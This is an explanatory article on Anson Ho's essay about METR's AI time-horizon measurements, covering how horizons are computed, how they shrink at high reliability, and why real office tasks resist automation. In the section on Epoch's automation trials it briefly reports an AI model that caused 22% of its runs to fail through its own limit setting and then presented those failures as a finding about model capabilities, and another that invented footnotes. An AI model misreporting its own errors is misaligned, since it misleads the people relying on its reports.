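# Anson Ho's "Where's my ten minute AGI?": AI time horizons and economic impact

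## What did Ho ask, and what is a time horizon?

"Where's my ten minute AGI?" is an essay by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence. It appeared on 2 May 2025 in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter. Contributors to the newsletter give their own views, in pieces that are shorter and more opinionated than the organisation's formal reports. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Ho asked why AI systems that can often do an hour's worth of skilled programming had not taken over ordinary tasks that take a person a few minutes.

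Ho wrote the essay in response to a March 2025 graph from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The graph plotted the length of the tasks that successive AI systems could complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. The best system could complete tasks of about one hour roughly half the time, and this length had been doubling about every seven months. But Ho observed that most emails take less than an hour to write, and billions of people still spend part of their day writing them.

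METR's staff knew that their graph seemed not to match everyday experience. They conceded in the accompanying announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that the best AI agents could not reliably handle even remote executive assistance, a job that presumably involves a lot of email. They explained that the models could do some tasks that take experts hours but were reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes. Ho thought this was part of the answer but not the largest part, for reasons that depend on details of the measurement.

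### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is a length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system has a stated chance of success. The figure of one hour is a 50% horizon. To compute it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put together 170 tasks from three collections:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people anywhere from a minute to about 30 hours.
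- RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, at about eight hours each for an expert.
- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) is a set of 66 single steps of 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote it because the older models fail everything longer than a minute, and without very short tasks there would have been nothing to measure them by.

A program scores every task automatically, which is one reason so many of the tasks involve software. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, gave other reasons in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR worries most about AI that could speed up AI research or attack computer systems, so it wants to measure those skills, and AI developers concentrate on them too. Rein also explained the choice of task length as the measure. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) usually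 get harder by requiring rarer expertise. By 2025 models could answer olympiad questions that very few people can answer, yet they often failed at jobs slightly harder than booking a flight. Using task length was an attempt to measure roughly how many actions a system can string together without losing track of the task.

METR pays professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt tasks so that it can time them. They had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They threw out the failures and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person would not dominate the result. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes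 and the ordinary average is 70. The researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 of the HCAST tasks, and they rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours.

Throwing out failures matters because nearly half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. Rein defended the choice by saying that a failure gives little information, since the person may have been bored or may never have used the one tool that the task needs. But leaving failures out biases the measured task lengths, and therefore the horizons, downward. In METR (2026), a list of the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors notes that counting a failed attempt as a sign that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted would raise the measured lengths.

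The AI systems then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, inside a scaffold. This is a program that lets the model type commands and see the results. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, with no credit for partial progress. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the cut-off at human performance.

The last step is a curve. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

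where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, fixes how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read as odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, with natural logarithms. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 1. A 30-minute task then has odds of two to one, a 67% chance, and a two-hour task has a 33% chance. Nothing special happens at one hour, and a stricter success rate on the same curve gives a much shorter horizon.

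Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, gives the example of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining tasks.

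Human time is a fairly good guide to difficulty across METR's whole range of tasks. Its logarithm accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a curve flexible enough to follow the data. They found that difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Most emails presumably fall in the 2 to 30 minute range, where human time is a poor measure of difficulty even for software tasks.

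### The results of March 2025

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the original paper, at 59 minutes. Models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through the best models since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

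A revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, lists OpenAI's o3 as having the longest horizon, at 110 minutes, and reports a doubling time of 207 days. It lists GPT-2, the 2019 model that starts the series, at two seconds. Going from two seconds to 59 minutes takes just under eleven doublings, and six years at 212 days per doubling gives a little over ten, so the trend line and its end points agree well. The researchers trust the slope more than any single horizon estimate, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' horizons together. The estimates are long out of date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a horizon of about a work week for the leading models of November 2026.

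The hour in a one-hour time horizon is how long the task takes a person, and it measures how hard the task is. People often mistake it for how long the AI can work on its own. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, since a thousand people could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By this rule, an hour spent on twenty unrelated emails is twenty tasks of three minutes each, well inside the horizon of a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes Ho's puzzle harder to explain.

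### What a "ten minute AGI" would be

Ho does not define "ten minute AGI", but the phrase has an obvious precedent in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) by Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting. Ngo proposed that people stop treating AGI as a single threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. METR describes its own measure as similar, and *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people, treats METR's horizon as a way of putting Ngo's idea into practice. But Ngo's definition and METR's measure have very different requirements.

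| Human time | What Ngo's t-AGI must do better than most experts | A METR task of about that length |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| One minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts, justify an opinion | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| One hour | Diagnose patients, give legal opinions, write short articles, run errands online | Write a script that converts data files from one format to another |
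| One day | Negotiate business deals, run experiments, review scientific papers | Speed up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips |

Ngo's column covers most of the work educated people do, while METR's covers software. Ngo also requires the system to beat most experts, whereas METR requires only a passing score half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon on METR's tasks may therefore be far from a one-hour AGI. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that their forecasts of a one-month horizon on software tasks are not forecasts of a "1-month AGI".

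One of the predictions in Ngo's post also concerned ten-minute tasks. Ngo thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. Ho's essay came out eight months before that deadline. In the comments on Ngo's post, a reader objected that tasks of equal length could differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Summarising an enormous book and doing original research on a new sensor might each take a person a month, the reader argued, but AI would learn to do the summary far sooner. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all tasks of the same length at once, but expected the gaps to be smaller than one would otherwise think. Much of Ho's essay is about how large those gaps are.

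### Ho's answer and its limits

Ho gives three reasons why an AI with a one-hour time horizon can still fail at ten-minute jobs. Horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to other kinds of work, where they can be many times shorter or longer. Horizons are also much shorter when the AI has to succeed nearly every time. And real tasks are bound up with other tasks and depend on things the AI has no way of knowing, such as what the sender of an email said over lunch last week. Ho thinks the difference between domains is probably the most important reason.

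That ranking is a judgement. Ho gives no weights and says it is hard to quantify how much each reason matters. He does say that all of them are strong enough to explain why many tasks that take an hour, or even ten minutes, remain unautomated. If so, we can't tell which reason is responsible just from the fact that people still write their own email, so each needs its own evidence.

In a note, Ho considers and sets aside a rival explanation, that the systems are good enough but people fail to use them. As evidence for it, he cites a forecasting game by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which players guess which questions GPT-4 can answer. The median player seems to have done worse than someone who put the chance at 50% every time. People who know so little about what a model can do may well not use it. He also cites, as evidence against the explanation, a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues,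 in which 27% of respondents said that they never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work. Only 14% said it was because they did not understand the tools, and 12% because they did not trust them.

Ho rightly calls this evidence weak. The most popular answer covers both people whom AI does not help and people whose employers do not ask them to use it. Someone who wrongly believes that AI is useless for their job would also choose that answer, and Carlini's game revealed just this kind of mistake. A better test is to give models the work and check the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did this with six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Underuse cannot explain that result, but the result comes from a single workplace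 and does not rule out underuse elsewhere.

Ho objects to reading METR's graph to mean that "AIs can do most tasks that humans can do in 1 hour". He had seen people on Twitter read it this way and doubted that anyone at METR would agree. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for AI, made the same distinction in *The latest AI scaling graph*, writing that people on social media had applied the findings to tasks in general, which the paper had not done. METR's staff have since put considerable effort into correcting this reading. Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, said that people were "reading too much into the graph", in a remark that Thompson quotes from MIT Technology Review. In January 2026, METR stated that a time horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI.

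Ho and METR disagree less than the essay's title might suggest. Ho accepts that METR found exponential improvement on the kinds of tasks usually found in software benchmarks, and he puts more weight on the seven-month doubling time than on the one-hour time horizon itself.

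## How much shorter is the horizon when the work must nearly always be right?

Ho's second reason is that a 50% success rate is too low for most work. METR calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at an 80% success rate is about 15 minutes. Ho thinks real tasks often require 95% or higher, and estimates that the model's one-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to less than a minute at 99%. If so, that would help explain why people don't trust such a system with ten-minute jobs.

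### From one hour to 36 seconds

Ho's estimate follows from the odds form of METR's curve, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, where p is the success rate, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% horizon, so β is 1 and the odds of success are h/t. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, so if the 50% horizon is an hour, the 99% horizon is an hour divided by 99, or about 36 seconds. In general, the horizon at success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

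When β is 1, the chance of success is h/(h + t). Statisticians use the same formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, for contests in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using it to understand METR's data, with the length of a task as the strength of the AI's opponent. Under this model, a system with a one-hour horizon completes a ten-minute task 60 times out of 70, or 86% of the time.

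Ho concludes only that requiring reliability can shrink the one-hour horizon "by more than ten-fold". A reduction that large requires odds of success above ten to one, or a success rate above 91%. Ho admits not knowing what success rate to require in general, and says this weakens the argument. The essay's only example is self-driving cars, which obviously need a rate far above 91%, but it is less obvious that email does.

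In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, got similar numbers from a different curve. He assumed that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. Its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. We would expect this if a long task were a chain of short steps that all had to go right. An AI with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter.

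| Required success rate | One-hour system, METR's curve (β = 1) | One-hour system, Ord's half-life | GPT-5, METR's curve (β ≈ 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 min | 60 min | 137 min |
| 80% | 15 min | 19 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 6.7 min | 9.1 min | 9.2 min |
| 95% | 3.2 min | 4.4 min | 3.7 min |
| 99% | 36 sec | 52 sec | 29 sec |

The GPT-5 column shows how fragile the bottom row is. GPT-5's 50% horizon is more than twice as long as the one-hour system's, yet its calculated 99% horizon is shorter. The calculation is more likely magnifying a small error than showing that GPT-5 is really worse at half-minute tasks. If the 50% horizon is fixed, doubling the 80% horizon makes the 99% horizon ten times longer. GPT-5's 80% figure comes from tdko, a LessWrong user who posts METR's results, and its 95% confidence interval in the same thread is 8 to 65 minutes. The two ends of that interval give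 99% horizons of less than a second and nearly 12 minutes.

GPT-5's curve was probably too flat. In a research note, METR (2026) reports that a mistake in its fitting procedure made every model's curve slightly too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, seven months after it published GPT-5's results. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data and got a slope (β) of 1.11 for GPT-5. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, this slope gives an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of a little over two minutes, which is more than four times the 99% horizon in the table.

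Ho's claim that the horizon shrinks ten-fold is much better supported than the 36-second figure. When the required success rate is 95%, a one-hour horizon shrinks 19-fold on METR's curve and 13.5-fold on Ord's. GPT-5's horizon shrinks 37-fold with the original numbers and 14-fold with Zhao's slope.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR thinks it has too little data to measure a 99% horizon. It estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Simple probability gives a similar figure, since an AI with a true success rate of 99% has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. The tasks would also have to be almost free of defects. If 2% of them were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

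Another problem is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't follow the data closely at both the short and the long end. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

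The success rate on METR's curve also approaches 100% very quickly as tasks get shorter. Hamilton (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, calls this "an illusion of perfection", since even the best systems make some random errors. If an AI fails more than 1% of the time on trivial tasks, it can't reach 99% reliability on tasks of any length. One of METR's alternative curves therefore caps the success rate at 99.5%. Adding that cap to Ho's calculation cuts the 99% horizon from 36 seconds to 18.

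Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data that lets the risk of failure change over time. For every AI, the fitted risk per minute fell as the task went on. This persuaded Ord, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he dropped the assumption that the risk is constant. He also pointed out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's curve fits slightly better, but not by enough to settle which to use.

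Zhao objects that such a curve cannot show whether the risk falls within a task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but high in some tasks and low in others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks will come from the low-risk ones. Overall success then declines more slowly than a single half-life predicts, just as it would if the risk fell during each task. Running the same task several times helps distinguish these explanations. In Zhao's main analyses of repeated runs, no model showed clear evidence of falling risk, and five leading models in METR's older data showed signs of rising risk. That result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the difficulty of tasks varies equally at all lengths.

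If tasks of equal length do vary this much, a high-reliability horizon depends mainly on how common the unusually hard short tasks are. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects the hard tasks, because they fit it to all the attempts. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave recent AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's estimate was low because it included tasks whose human completion times were only guesses. Because estimates of the 80% horizon differ this much, nobody can know the 99% horizon to within a factor of ten.

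The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes affects Ho's estimate more directly. Ho assumes that the odds of success rise steadily as tasks get shorter, so a one-hour system should succeed on 67% of half-hour tasks and 97% of two-minute tasks. But if these tasks are about equally hard for an AI, the two rates should be much closer. If a system succeeds 88% of the time across the whole range, someone who needs 85% can give it half-hour tasks, but someone who needs 90% can't even give it two-minute ones. A small difference in the required success rate then changes the horizon 15-fold, and the one-hour system's horizons at 80%, 90% and 95% all fall in this range. Giving an AI ten-minute tasks instead of half-hour ones may therefore do little to improve reliability.

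Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's curve fits worst for AIs of GPT-4's generation, while for the strongest AIs their curves and METR's are nearly the same. But two curves that look the same on a graph can still give different 99% horizons, because one may show a 98% success rate where the other shows 99.5%.

### People fail too

METR's human baseliners succeeded on nearly all tasks that take a few seconds, but only about half of those that take an hour. By that measure, their 50% horizon was not much longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It seems unfair to expect an AI to succeed 99% of the time on tasks that about half of professionals fail.

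Ho answers that many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to AI. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up because they were bored or interrupted. METR's pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or switch to a task where they expected to earn more. Employees usually can't do that, so the baseliners' failure rate is a poor estimate of how often people fail at their own jobs. But METR mentions research suggesting that people fail even at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Requiring 99% success on a ten-minute task would therefore hold AI to about the standard people reach on trivial ones, and Ho's 95% is more reasonable for ordinary office work.

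Some researchers would drop the fixed success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another LessWrong post, compares the AI with the baseliners at each task length and defines the horizon as the length at which people become more reliable than the AI. The result depends heavily on how good the people are. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from a result of this method, but in the discussion there, a defender of the method acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. The method needs much better data on people before it can answer Ho.

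METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, which also affects the AI's curve. People fail more at long tasks, so counting the failures would probably increase the estimated times for those tasks the most. The AI's 50% horizon would then rise, but its curve would flatten, and the gap between its 50% and 99% horizons would widen. Correcting for human failures could therefore strengthen Ho's point about reliability.

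Human success also declines differently from AI success as tasks get longer. Ord noted that the baseliners' success rate fell to 50% at about an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, it would have been 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better than AIs at repairing their earlier mistakes. But a mixture of strong and weak baseliners would produce the same pattern, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks does for AIs.

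### When someone can catch the errors

An unreliable assistant can still save time if its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a person gives an AI a task that they could do themselves in ten minutes. They spend c minutes on a check that finds every error, and redo the task if the AI got it wrong. If the AI succeeds with probability p, delegating takes c + 10(1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than ten whenever c is below 10p. With the 86% success rate of a one-hour system, any check shorter than 8.6 minutes saves time, and a two-minute check brings the average down to 3.4 minutes. Even an AI that fails half the time is faster on average if checking takes less than five minutes.

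The person also has to write instructions, and that time counts towards c. Failures can take longer to fix than the original task would have taken to do. If fixing a failed attempt takes 20 minutes, an AI that succeeds half the time saves nothing, however quick the check. METR expects that as AIs improve, they will need help less often, but their failures will be more complex and take more human work to fix. The check may also miss errors. If it misses one in ten, the 86% system leaves about 1.4% of the tasks wrong, which is close to the 1% that the 99% standard allows.

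Ho's argument is therefore strongest for work where checking is slow or comes too late. A passenger can't review a self-driving car's turn before the car makes it. METR likewise says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify. Most emails are easy to check, since the sender can usually read a draft faster than write one, so the need to check AI drafts for mistakes is a poor explanation of why people still write so many emails themselves.

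Checking would matter less if people knew which tasks the AI can do. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. Someone who could tell these groups apart could delegate the first with little checking and do the second themselves. Without that knowledge, trying again doesn't help much. If the AI had an even chance on every task, a second attempt would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%, but when a third of the tasks are impossible for it, no number of attempts can raise the rate above about two thirds.

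The pattern extends well beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. METR's type of curve predicts about 60% if attempts are independent. But a perfect record over a few attempts doesn't prove 99% reliability, since an AI that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The results of Carlini's forecasting game also suggest that people are bad at guessing which tasks a model can do.

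## Why do short everyday tasks still need a person?

Ho's third reason is that real tasks come bundled with other tasks and depend on information that AI systems don't have. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a stranger can do them from the instructions and files provided. Ho illustrates the difference in his essay for Epoch AI by listing four kinds of email he had received over the past year and what an AI would have lacked in dealing with each.

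| Email | What an AI would have lacked |
|---|---|
| A possible job, and a chat about it | Whether Ho was interested, and when he was free |
| A follow-up to an earlier conversation about a project | What the two people had said |
| A request for feedback on someone's work | Expertise in that particular topic |
| Advice for people interested in Epoch's kind of work | What the work is like for a person, and how Epoch runs on the inside |

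Ho sees two common elements in these tasks: the model lacks facts and doesn't know his preferences. The request for feedback doesn't quite fit, because it calls for expertise, which is an ability. A better model might have that expertise without learning anything about Ho, but no model can work out from a recruiter's email whether he wants to change jobs.

A person can write an email following up on a conversation in three minutes because they already know what to say. To have an AI write it, they must first explain what happened in the conversation, which is nearly as much work as writing the email themselves.

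To automate email fully, people would have to give the AI this knowledge in advance. Ho thinks calendar access is easy to arrange. Conversations are much harder, because someone would have to record them routinely, keep the recordings secure and deal with the privacy problems, and people would have to get used to having much of their day recorded. The AI would also need information on how its user likes to write and which opportunities interest them. Ho thinks tasks throughout the economy depend on this kind of knowledge, and that this is an important reason why firms have usually had to reorganise their work to automate it.

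### Splitting work into one-second tasks

Ho finds it absurd to conclude that an AI could do every job because it could do every one-second task. People can in principle split any job into one-second steps, but the steps depend on each other's context. Typing the next word of a reply to a recruiter takes about a second, but the choice between "delighted" and "afraid" depends on whether Ho wants the job. It is also hard to tell which step caused a failure, a problem that machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. If the reply offends the recruiter, each word may still have been a sensible continuation of the words before it.

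In METR's results from early 2025, models almost always managed tasks shorter than four minutes but rarely finished anything longer than four hours, even though a four-hour task contains sixty four-minute stretches. Part of the explanation is that small risks add up, as in Ord's half-life. An AI that gets 99.9% of one-second steps right has less than a 3% chance of getting through an hour, or 3,600 steps, without a mistake. Someone also has to decide how to divide the task, pass the right information to each piece and notice when a piece has gone wrong. This requires understanding the whole job, so the hardest part remains even after the job is split up.

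### METR's evidence on messiness and context

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the messiness of real work affects AI performance. They listed 16 features that make a task less like a benchmark item, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or the lack of purely automatic scoring, and scored each task by how many it had. Among HCAST and RE-Bench tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models had improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no plateau on the messier ones.

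If this holds for work in general, messiness delays automation without stopping it. But METR could test only a narrow range of messiness. Few of its tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or can be ruined by a single mistake, so even the messier ones are much less messy than ordinary office work.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, METR took five issues, or requests for a fix or change, from one of its own software projects and compared how long they took the project's maintainers and outside contractors. On the issues that both groups attempted, the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower. One issue required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes, and three AI models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. The contractors were often unfamiliar with the project's tools. The models weren't, but they struggled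 with the larger context of the code.

The models succeeded about as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than it would expect from the maintainers' times. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times were the same elsewhere, a one-hour horizon would cover only 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the job. That would nearly answer Ho's question by itself, but the ratio comes from four comparisons in a single project.

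METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. But even a newcomer's time can overstate the work in a short task. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts by people it had timed doing its tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute METR task may involve only a few minutes of real work.

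Short tasks also leave little time for checking the AI's work. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review an attempt at one of the five issues. If a check takes that long, delegating a five-minute task saves time only when the AI succeeds more than 70% of the time. Easier issues were generally quicker to check, so the threshold for them is probably lower.

### Passing the tests without finishing the job

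An AI can also have the context it needs and still produce work that nobody would accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. The maintainers discuss everything in public, and METR read all the issues and concluded that none required private knowledge.

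The researchers ran tests that the original human programmer had written and the agent could not see, and the agent's code passed 38% of the time. They then reviewed its work on 15 of the issues by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without substantial further work. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of fault they looked for, which included poor documentation and formatting as well as code that didn't work. Four of the 15 had passed all the hidden tests, but the agent had not written adequate tests of its own for any of them.

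The sample is small, and the 38% figure has an uncertainty of plus or minus 19 percentage points. Both projects also have very high standards, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning. Other software teams might have accepted some of the work.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a submission up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Both are well below 1.3 hours, so a submission that isn't up to standard may still be a useful draft. But METR describes these estimates as very rough. It also took the issues from an earlier trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

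The agent did not meet all the projects' requirements at once, even though it could read their code and documentation, so missing information can't explain these failures. The result supports Ho's claim that real tasks are bundles of smaller ones more than his claim that AI lacks context.

### Trying to automate Epoch

In February 2026, Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his own job, trying to get AI agents to do them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). He chose tasks he expected to be difficult for AI, and counted a success only if he would use the result in practice.

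| Task | What happened | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | When Ho expected an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation | Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article about a survey of AI forecasts | Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs, links and some of the survey questions; after about forty comments from Ho, he would still rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
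| Move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Claude struggled to copy the text; ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Missing context explains only a little of why these tasks still need a person. For the GATE task, the AI had the academic paper and the original website. Ho thinks the article Claude wrote suffered partly because Claude knew too little about his preferences, but also because it was poor at analysing data and making graphs. Moving an article takes two hours of tedious work but needs hardly any background. Ho relates the AI's failure at this task to differences between domains, since METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its main figures, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes.

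Ho doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three tasks, because he would probably work on something else. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the staff would still need to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording. He argues that people who use a list of a job's current tasks to predict when it will disappear will usually pick too early a date.

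Epoch has since expanded this exercise into the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the items on a checklist of what Epoch would require from an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

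A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may be meeting the easier items, and one serious mistake can make the rest unusable. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. However good the rest of the report was, someone using it would have to notice the mistake and run the experiment again.

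The average is also misleading because an AI can meet most of the requirements and still rarely complete a whole task. Suppose a task has ten rubric items, all of them necessary, and an AI has an independent 65% chance of meeting each. It will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. If the chance for each item rises to 80%, it will meet all ten 11% of the time, and at 95% it will do so 60% of the time. Real rubric items aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how scores could rise for a long time with little effect on the amount of work automated, and then a small further rise could automate a great deal.

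Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that AI can do keeps the average score down, so future scores could understate progress. The models did worse on design tasks that required judgement. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, the model produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

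Six models fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so weak benchmark results don't explain why they fell short.

AI does much better when someone has already separated the task from its surroundings. Ho notes that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic professional tasks that take experts about seven hours on average, while agents were failing at his own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and two similar benchmarks and finds their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise, but they don't think high scores would mean AI could do a digital profession from end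 to end.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't show how AI performs in offices generally. The Remote Labor Index, one of the benchmarks in that review, covers freelance work in fields from architecture to audio. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's. The newest models complete substantially more of these projects than their predecessors did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Freelancers are usually outsiders working from a brief, so if context is a major obstacle for AI, it should take over freelance projects sooner than similar work by permanent staff.

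### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's own AI researchers without anyone stepping in. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

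The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Similarly, at Epoch, models did better on clearly defined tasks.

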